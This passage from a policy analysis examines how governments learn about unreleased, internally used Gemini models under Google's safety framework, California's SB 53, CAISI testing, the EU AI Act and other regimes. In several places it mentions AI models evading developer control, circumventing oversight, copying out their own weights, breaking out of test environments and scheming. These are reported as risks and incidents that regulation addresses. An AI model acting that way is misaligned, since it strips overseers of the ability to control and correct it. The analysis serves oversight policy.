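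Security is another reason to limit disclosure. A notice under section 5.2 describes a dangerous model whose protection is incomplete, and that information could help someone steal the model. Google has good reason to write few of these notices and to restrict who reads them.

The clause does not stop Google from telling governments more than it promises. *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, in The Indian Express, mentions a voluntary US government process that Google joined with Argon. That process was separate from the clause and did not require a model to pose an unmitigated risk.

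These arguments are convincing for alert thresholds but much less so for models that have reached a CCL. Since version 3.0, Google has defined its misuse CCLs by "additional expected harm at severe scale". Without safeguards, a model at one of these levels would add to expected severe harm, so Google's earlier remark about conservative levels gives little reassurance, and Google has dropped it. Whether governments hear about such a model now depends mostly on how Google judges its own safeguards.

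That opinion may be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a safety case when the developer writes it. When they reviewed DeepMind's safety case on scheming, they raised new concerns that materially affected the case's scope. Under section 5.2, the people who accept a flawed safety case also remove the reason to notify a government, whose experts might have found the flaw. An official who receives no notification cannot tell whether Google has no model at a CCL or has one it wrongly believes is safe.

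Google also benefits from deciding that a risk is mitigated, because it can then continue with the model without explaining the matter to a regulator. It has reason to be careful too, since a serious incident would do it great damage. But that reason existed before any notification clause, and the purpose of notifying a government is to add a check by someone who doesn't share the company's interests.

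Google could answer much of this objection while keeping the advantages of a narrow trigger. It could confidentially tell one agency whenever a model reached a CCL and explain why it considered the risk mitigated. Version 3.1 contains only five CCLs, and a company builds few frontier models in a year, so the agency would receive few reports. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to make a similar commitment to notify authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, and to make the thresholds measurable.

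Requiring disclosure before a model reaches a critical capability level should not seem strange to Google DeepMind's leadership. According to Business Standard, Demis Hassabis has proposed outside review of frontier models before release, whatever level they have reached. The review would test for cyber and biological threats and for attempts by AI agents to get around safety guardrails.

Even if Google confidentially notified governments whenever a model reached a critical capability level (CCL), those notices would not cover models that might have reached one but that Google was still unsure about. Google would decide when to conclude that a model had reached a CCL, and it could keep using the model in the meantime.

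## What California requires about internal use

Google's notification clause is voluntary, and it applies only after Google finds that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, creates legal duties that don't depend on such a finding. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, send a state agency summaries of certain risk assessments, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have made the largest developers submit to outside safety audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

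### Which companies and models the law covers

A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that number. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the original training run of any older model that the developer built on.

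These definitions leave some doubt about whether the law covers models that Google builds only for its staff. If Google fine-tunes a large Gemini model into a coding assistant for its engineers, the operations used to train the original model count towards the threshold. But Google could argue that a coding assistant is not "designed for generality of output" and so is not a foundation model.

A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, so a company can come under the law long before it releases anything. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company can't avoid this category by placing its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

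Google easily passes the revenue test. When Newsom signed the law, the California Governor's Office (2025) named Google as one of three California companies that had passed $3 trillion in value. The computing test is harder for outsiders to check because the law creates no register of covered developers. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies to assess for themselves whether they meet the thresholds. Nobody seems to doubt that Google does, and McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* lists Google DeepMind among the laboratories the law covers.

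*Deploying* a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to great harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of these things:

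- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, an incident must involve both the scale of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct, so the legal definition differs from the levels in Google's framework. Jefferson Public Radio instead lists mass deaths, weapons and billion-dollar losses as alternatives.

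| Google's level | Closest part of the legal definition | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Expert-level help with a weapon | Closely |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Partly, since Google's level also covers help for human attackers |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 | None, unless the model commits extortion or theft by itself | Poorly |
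| Stealth and situational awareness tracked capability level (TCL) | Evading control | Closely, although Google treats the harm as significant rather than severe |
| Machine learning R&D acceleration and automation level 1 | None directly | Only if faster research leads to one of the listed kinds of conduct |

The difference in the cyber domain matters especially for internal use. The legal definition of catastrophic risk would cover an attack by a group of AI agents that nobody is watching, but it may not cover an attack that a Google engineer directs a model through, however much damage it does, because the engineer is overseeing the model. Google could therefore correctly conclude that employee use of a model poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, even after finding that the model has reached Google's cyber CCL.

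### The published framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, some of which concern models that the public can't yet use. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights and how it reviews risk assessments and mitigations when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The final subject is how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

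The Legislature set no minimum safety standard and lets each developer choose its own methods and thresholds, but a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. If Google relies on the Frontier Safety Framework to comply, some of its voluntary promises have become enforceable. Google could face a penalty, for example, if it began a high-risk internal deployment without the approval that the framework calls for. The law does much less to make Section 5.2 enforceable, because Google only "aims" to inform governments and it would be hard to prove that the company had not tried.

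Google doesn't state in the framework that this is its SB 53 document. Anthropic wrote a separate one, announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Frontierrisk reports that OpenAI has also published a separate framework. It found that Google did not appear to have done so, and tentatively welcomed this. Google's framework refers to SB 53 only in a footnote, which links to Anthropic's page.

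Version 3.1 of the framework is nevertheless very probably the document Google uses to comply with SB 53. The law requires developers to explain how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new public report, and Google now describes how it determines whether it has made "a substantial modification". Developers must also describe their internal governance, and version 3.1 was the first to include a section on it. If Google denied that the framework served this purpose, it would have to point to another published document or admit that it had none.

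The framework fits the duty well for models that get round oversight. Google defines its stealth and situational awareness TCL partly by a model's ability to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms", which is almost the statute's wording. It promises periodic assessments of such models, which must take high-risk internal deployments into account. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. However, Google doesn't say how often it will carry out these assessments, and the promise applies only once it knows that a model has reached the level.

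Google has also described its approach to preventing misuse by employees, which relies on background checks and access restrictions. The Legislature asked only for a description of the approach, and a court would probably accept this one.

The framework matches the statute less closely on extensive internal use. Version 3.0 called for review of "large scale" internal deployments, which was close to the statute's "extensively", but Google changed "large scale" to "high-risk" less than four months after the law took effect. A company-wide rollout for office work would be extensive use, yet the framework no longer requires approval for it. The statute doesn't settle whether that is enough. Google could argue that it has described its approach, which is to review dangerous uses. An official could respond that the Legislature expected some review before any extensive use, because it named extensive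 use in the same phrase as release.

When a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the list of changes to version 3.1, Google gives a reason for only one item, the higher security level at the misuse CCLs. The change from "large scale" to "high-risk" isn't on the list.

### Summaries for the Office of Emergency Services

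SB 53 also requires large developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries, which the public doesn't get, are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing.

Read by itself, this sentence covers only existing assessments, so a developer that has made none has nothing to summarise. The Legislature could easily have required a new assessment every quarter if it had wanted one.

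A developer's framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must follow the process it describes. A framework that provided for no such assessment would hardly meet this requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* states the duty more strongly, saying that the framework "must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use". The Legislature also directed that the act be "liberally construed" to achieve its purposes, and one stated purpose is to alert policymakers to serious risks. The better reading is that a developer must assess the risk from internal use in some way but can decide in its framework which models to assess and when.

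Google has wide latitude in using that discretion. The framework clearly calls for an assessment of internal use when a model has reached the stealth and situational awareness TCL, or when Google plans a high-risk internal deployment of a model at a machine learning R&D level. It does not call for one if the model is below those levels or if Google has not yet determined whether the model has reached them.

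Google might or might not count two other kinds of assessment. The first is the critical capability assessment. Google could say that this test concerns release, but Cal OES could answer that it measures what the model can do for anyone, including employees who already have it. The second is Google's judgement about rogue employees. Google writes in the framework that "our current assessment" of the misuse domains shows that its baseline controls deal with insider risk. At least for biological and chemical weapons, that sounds like an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so Google should arguably have sent Cal OES a summary of it.

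California law requires Google to send Cal OES a summary of an assessment whether the result is reassuring or alarming. In this respect, the law requires more than section 5.2. For example, if Google accepted a safety case for using a model to automate research, arguing that the model could not escape control, section 5.2 would not require notice, but Google would still have to send Cal OES a summary.

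The summary may still contain very little. The law lists what the public report must contain, but has no such list for the summaries. A developer doesn't expressly have to name the model, give the date of the assessment, count the employees with access or attach the test results. It doesn't have to tell Cal OES that a model has reached one of its capability levels either. An earlier version of the bill came closer to requiring this. A July 2025 analysis for a California Assembly committee described amendments under which developers "must disclose when their models exceed these thresholds", but the final law has no such provision.

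The schedule is also flexible, since it only has to be reasonable and doesn't need Cal OES's approval. A company might defend a six-month schedule by saying that its models change slowly, but a developer that releases several models a year would find that hard to argue.

The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but it does not specify what the agency must do with summaries about internal use. It also gives Cal OES no express power to demand the full assessment or to stop employees from using a model. A summary can still be useful if someone with technical knowledge reads it and calls the company with questions, but Google would not have to answer all of them.

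### The public report at release

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer can include all this in a larger document, such as a model card.

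A developer must publish the report only if it deploys the model, which means giving it to a third party. Internal use does not trigger the requirement, no matter how many employees have access or for how long.

The requirement is less clear for limited releases. If Google gives an outside laboratory access to a model only to evaluate it, Google does not have to file a report. If it gives the same model to a bank that wants to find flaws in its own software, the bank is using the model, and the report would probably be due even though the public has no access. A programme for trusted cyber defenders could include both evaluation and use, so whether Google had to report would depend on the programme's primary purpose. The Legislature also did not define "third party", so it is uncertain whether another company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, would count as one.

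The report can reveal something about earlier internal use because it must summarise the assessments Google made under its framework before release. But Google doesn't have to say when employees first received the model or when it concluded that the model had reached a critical capability level, so readers could learn that a model is dangerous but not how long it has been dangerous.

### Secrecy, false statements and penalties

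The summaries that Cal OES receives are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request documents held by state agencies. A journalist who requests Google's summary can expect a refusal. Cal OES must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature explained that such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to protect details of a weapons test, but a less convincing reason to hide the date a company filed.

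The secrecy may also keep the information from other officials. The law lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. A cautious lawyer at Cal OES could conclude that the agency has no clear permission to share them, even with a federal body that tests models. Google can still publish its own summary.

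A developer may redact its published framework or transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules apply only to text that a developer removes, so if Google never wrote about internal use, they don't require it to explain the omission.

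The ban on false statements is broader than the rules on documents. A developer may not say anything materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban could cover what a spokesperson tells a newspaper about a model that only employees use, because it isn't limited to official filings or released models. It doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The law does not require Google to answer questions from the press.

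Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and can reach $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that private parties can't enforce the law, apart from whistleblowers who face retaliation. For a company worth $3 trillion, the maximum penalty for one violation is comparable to a 33-cent fine for someone with $1 million. Penalties could add up, but the Legislature didn't say whether, for example, three missed summaries would count as one violation or three. Google would probably worry more about a public lawsuit than about the money.

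The Attorney General would first have to find out that something was missing. Cal OES would know if a summary did not arrive on schedule, but it could not tell from that whether Google had made an assessment. The law also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. A secrecy term in a federal contract could therefore limit what California receives.

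### A model used from February and released in July

Suppose Google's researchers start using a new model on 1 February 2027 and Google releases it to customers on 1 July, 150 days later. Google sends its summaries to Cal OES at the end of each quarter. In March, it assesses whether the model could evade control inside the company, and in June it runs the full critical capability assessment. The table shows what information others would then have about the model.

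| Date | What happens at Google | What Cal OES holds | What the public holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Researchers start to use the model | Nothing | Nothing beyond the general framework |
| 15 March | Google finishes the assessment of internal use | Nothing yet | Nothing new |
| 31 March | Google sends its quarterly summary | A summary of the March assessment | Nothing new |
| 10 June | Google finds that the model has reached the CBRN CCL | Nothing new | Nothing new |
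| 30 June | Google sends its next summary | A summary of the June assessment, if Google thinks it concerns internal use | Nothing new |
| 1 July | Google releases the model with safeguards | The same summaries and the public report | A transparency report with summaries of the assessments and their results |

In this example, Google follows the law and is fairly open, yet Cal OES waits 20 days to learn of the CBRN finding and might not receive it even then. The wait would have been 89 days if Google had finished the assessment of internal use on 2 April, just after sending its first summary. If Google had chosen a half-yearly schedule with a summary due at the end of June, the result of the March assessment could have arrived one day before release.

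Google might also not assess internal use in March. The framework requires an assessment only in certain cases, and researchers could be using a model that Google has not yet tested against the relevant levels. Cal OES would then have no information about the model until at least 30 June, when employees would have been using it for 149 days.

If Google cancelled the release on 30 June, the public would receive no report, and Cal OES would keep any summaries it had already received. If Google gave the model to a few companies on 1 May for use in their own work, it would have to publish the transparency report by that date, before it had finished its full assessment. The framework allows Google to skip the full assessment for some small releases like this, and Google would then have less to summarise in the report.

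### The law's first year

Cal OES has set up a secure portal for the summaries. The web page that links to it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the duty word for word but gives no guidance on what a summary should contain and no count of filings. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 will cover only safety incidents, so the public may never learn whether Google has sent a summary or which schedule it chose.

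The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge its effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He was also defending it against President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which discouraged states from regulating AI. A May 2026 copy of the statute at Counsel Stack, a legal database, has the same wording on confidential summaries as the law Newsom signed. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

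Much about how the law would work was still undecided in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to trust companies to manage risks while government bodies check their claims. It treats the level of detail in developers' frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and it calls for the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Cal OES may be gaining some of that expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works there.

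No penalty against Google under SB 53 appears to have become public by late November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI that month over cyberattacks by its AI agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The case, as CalMatters describes it, concerns harm to others, so it is unlikely to settle what a developer must tell Cal OES about internal use.

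In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains that one creates a framework for independent audits of AI models and the other creates a state register of auditors. Jefferson Public Radio reports that neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. Later that month, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules.

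His recommendations, released on 18 November, include independent safety tests "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under such a rule, an outsider could examine a model while only employees were using it. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. This would give officials a measure of the activity behind Google's machine learning R&D levels, which they now know about only from the company.

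These proposals have no legal force unless legislators adopt them, and legislators could not introduce new bills before they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a particular company.

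## Other ways governments see unreleased Google models

Governments can examine an unreleased Gemini model even if Google has not concluded that it has reached a critical capability level (CCL). US and British agencies test models that Google agrees to give them, and the European Union requires notice of models trained with computing power above a set threshold. However, most of these arrangements are for models that Google plans to release, so they can miss a model built only for its staff.

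### The testing agreement with CAISI

On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind signed a testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department. Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the government can evaluate models before and after public release, and developers may reduce or remove safeguards for the tests. This matters because Google defines its critical capability levels (CCLs) "without mitigations". If a model with safeguards refuses to write an attack, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one without them.

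CAISI looks mainly for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI can also test in classified environments. This presumably lets officials use secret knowledge of weapons or attack methods that they couldn't share with Google. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since August 2024, and that CAISI has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

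By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total covers all developers, so it doesn't show how many Gemini models CAISI had examined.

The agreement is voluntary, so Google decides which models to submit and when. Other developers have given outside testers access quite early. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking. CAISI and its British counterpart were among the testers, and at least one outside tester had continuous access for more than two weeks. OpenAI also gave at least one tester a "helpful-only" version, which it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both agencies access "at various stages of model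 development". Google could give similar access to a model that its engineers are already using. It could also offer CAISI a coding model that it never plans to sell, but a programme for testing models before public release gives it no particular reason to do so.

CAISI is also fragile, and no statute establishes it permanently. In April 2026, the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, reportedly over concerns about his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) but still had no permanent head, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff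 to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

### The federal process for cyber capabilities

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a separate process for cyber capabilities only. It directed several agencies to develop classified tests and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting other officials.

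Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The first of these steps is not tied to a release date, so Google could use it for a model that only employees have. The 30 days of access are less useful for such a model. Suppose Google's engineers start using a model in June, and Google plans to give it to a group of cyber defenders on 1 October. Under the order, government access would begin on 1 September at the earliest, about three months after the engineers started using it. If Google planned no outside release, there would be no date from which to count back the 30 days.

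The NSA's threshold is separate from Google's cyber CCL, so a model could be "covered" while Google considers it below the CCL, or the reverse. Google may not find out why, since the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that developers might learn little about how the government tests their models and would have limited means to challenge a designation. It also noted that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond.

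The government soon showed that it could act without a developer's consent. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. These cases involved models that were already available or about to be, but they would still make a developer think carefully before refusing a test that is formally voluntary.

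Two days after the controls ended, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating release standards with developers. Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the voluntary tests measure a model's offensive hacking capabilities before release.

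The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and obtained 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so. Google's participation with Gemini 4 Argon also became public, but the next Gemini model could go through the same tests without the public knowing.

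### Access for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had given it earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. No British law requires Google to provide a model, even though DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a partnership with the institute that includes joint research. One project simulates real work tasks to help predict how AI will affect the labour market. Such research builds trust and gives British officials regular contact with Google's researchers, but it can be done with a model that is already on sale and does not entitle the officials to see unreleased ones.

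UK AISI publishes some of its findings, and a developer may describe others in its own reports. Google's report on Argon has sections on independent external testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. The part on loss-of-control levels, which include Google's machine learning research levels, has no such section. Outside testers may have found that area harder to examine, because Google judges its research levels partly from its own progress.

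### Why a test is different from a notification

An agency that receives a model from Google can see what the model does, but may not know what Google has concluded about it. Google shares those conclusions when it notifies an agency under section 5.2 of its framework, which it could do without providing the model.

Suppose CAISI receives a checkpoint and finds that it can break into a realistic copy of a company's network. Google's testers tried a similar task with fewer tools and judged the model to be below the cyber CCL. CAISI now knows of a capability that Google has not declared, but its result doesn't trigger the notification clause, which depends on Google's own assessment. CAISI can only show Google the result and argue that the model has reached the level.

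An agency can also have access to a model without learning what Google knows about it. If a Gemini model had substantially accelerated Google's research, CAISI could test it for weeks on weapons and hacking tasks and not discover the acceleration, because the evidence would be in the work of Google's research teams. A notification from Google would help, but section 5.2 would not call for one if Google thought its safeguards had dealt with the risk.

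The secrecy can also work against Google. The NSA might discover in a classified test that a model is better at hacking than Google believes, and then share only part of the result. Google would keep applying its rules for a less capable model, including to employees who use it every day. Officials would have good reasons to keep the test secret, but they would be withholding information from the people best placed to add safeguards.

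The public may hear nothing in any of these cases. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. AP confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and reported that Congress had begun in August to ask why. The executive order also imposes nondisclosure requirements on access under the voluntary framework. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from CAISI's silence about a Gemini model, because the centre might have found nothing, found something serious or never received the model.

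### The duty to notify the European Commission

Google's duties in the European Union are binding. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

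The duty can therefore arise before release and even before training ends. According to the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, developers plan their computing resources in advance and can know early that a model will pass the threshold. If Google began a large training run in January for a model it planned to sell in Europe, the Commission could learn of it that winter.

The Commission would learn little from the notice about the model's dangers. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for the presumption means how much computing power was used to train it. Google would not yet have to say whether the model helps with weapons, and during training it might not know. Under Article 52, a government learns early that a large model exists, which neither CAISI's agreement nor the White House process guarantees.

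The act is much less clear about models for internal use. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, the duties also should not apply to a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. A model that only helps Google's researchers plan experiments probably falls outside the act. A model that writes much of the code for Google Search is a harder case, because Google could argue that its engineers would manage without it, while a regulator could argue that the product now depends on it.

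The Commission gets much more information about models that reach the market. Google has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the act. A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

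This report would give European officials much of what Google "may" share with a government under section 5.2, and they would get it even if Google considered the risk fully mitigated. But they would get it at release, which could be after months of use by Google employees. The code asks developers to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents. The code sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying out its own weights. The code covers incidents throughout a model's life, so a theft before release could trigger a report. A test result showing that the model has reached a CCL is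 not an incident, so it would not trigger one.

The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google, the maximum would be more than $10 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### New York and Illinois

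New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its revised text follows SB 53 closely and seems to require the same periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. If so, a second state office would receive information about models that only employees can use, although the summaries could be as brief as California allows. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

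Neither law requires Google to report when a model reaches a CCL. If a Gemini model reached the cyber CCL in February 2027 while only employees were using it, and nothing went wrong, New York would learn of it only if Google had assessed the risk from internal use and chosen to mention the CCL in its summary.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. An auditor checking whether Google follows its own framework could ask how it reached a finding about a model in internal use, and whether anyone approved a high-risk deployment before it began. State officials can't check either of these from a summary alone. But if the framework didn't call for an early test, the auditor couldn't fault Google for not running one.

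### The White House Accord and incident reports

On 29 September 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with President Trump and the leaders of five other companies. The companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each assess whether these controls work. Both should report to an independent committee of the board of directors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

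Because the accord covers training, Google should apply these controls to a model long before customers get it. An outside auditor could therefore see an internal model more than a year before Illinois starts requiring one. But the auditor reports to Google's board, and the accord, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, doesn't give any government agency a copy of the report. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

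On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, aimed particularly at systems that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they cover incidents in which an AI agent takes significant action against its operator's rules or controls without being told to. Under these practices, developers should voluntarily report such incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

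These practices suit internal models better than most of the other arrangements do. If a Gemini agent in a training run got past its network restrictions, Google would have a reason to report it and an agency to report it to, even if the model was years from release. If an employee directed the same agent to attack another company, the definition would not apply, because someone had instructed the agent. Reaching a CCL would not count as an incident either if the model behaved well.

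Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said on 17 October that the group was considering whether to make incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The group has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations.

### The routes compared

| Route | What triggers it | Does it reach a model used only internally? | What the government receives | Is it binding? | What becomes public |
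|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreement | Google submits a model | Only if Google chooses | Access to the model, possibly without safeguards | No | Little, since the centre has stopped publishing |
| Federal cyber process | Google asks for a decision or offers access | It can, but the 30 days of access depend on a planned release | Access to test cyber capabilities | No | Nothing, unless the government or Google chooses |
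| UK AISI | Google submits a model | Only if Google chooses | Access to the model | No | Some findings |
| EU notice under Article 52 | The model meets the condition for systemic risk, or Google learns that it will | Yes, before a planned EU release; probably not if it is only for staff | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Yes | The Commission's list of models with systemic risk |
| EU model report | Release in the EU | No | Evaluations, safeguards and the case for accepting the risk | The act's duties are; the code is a voluntary way to meet them | A summary, where necessary |
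| EU incident report | A serious incident | Possibly, if Google plans to release the model | An account of the incident and the response | Yes | No automatic publication |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A risk assessment, incident or release | Apparently, through summaries like California's | Summaries and incident reports | Yes | The framework and release reports |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The audit requirement | Possibly, if the framework covers internal use | Evidence of whether Google follows its framework, if the state obtains the findings | Yes | Depends on how much of the audit Google must publish |
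| White House Accord | Training or deployment of a frontier model | Yes | Nothing directly, since auditors report to the board | No | The accord itself |
| Federal incident practices | An AI agent breaks its operator's controls without instruction | Yes | Details of incidents and near-misses | No | Details where appropriate |

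## What was known about Gemini models, date by date

By October 2026, Google had acknowledged that five Gemini models had come close to a critical capability level (CCL), or might have: 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 4 Argon. The public learned of each finding when Google released the model or later. Google does not appear to have announced that any Gemini model had reached a CCL.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

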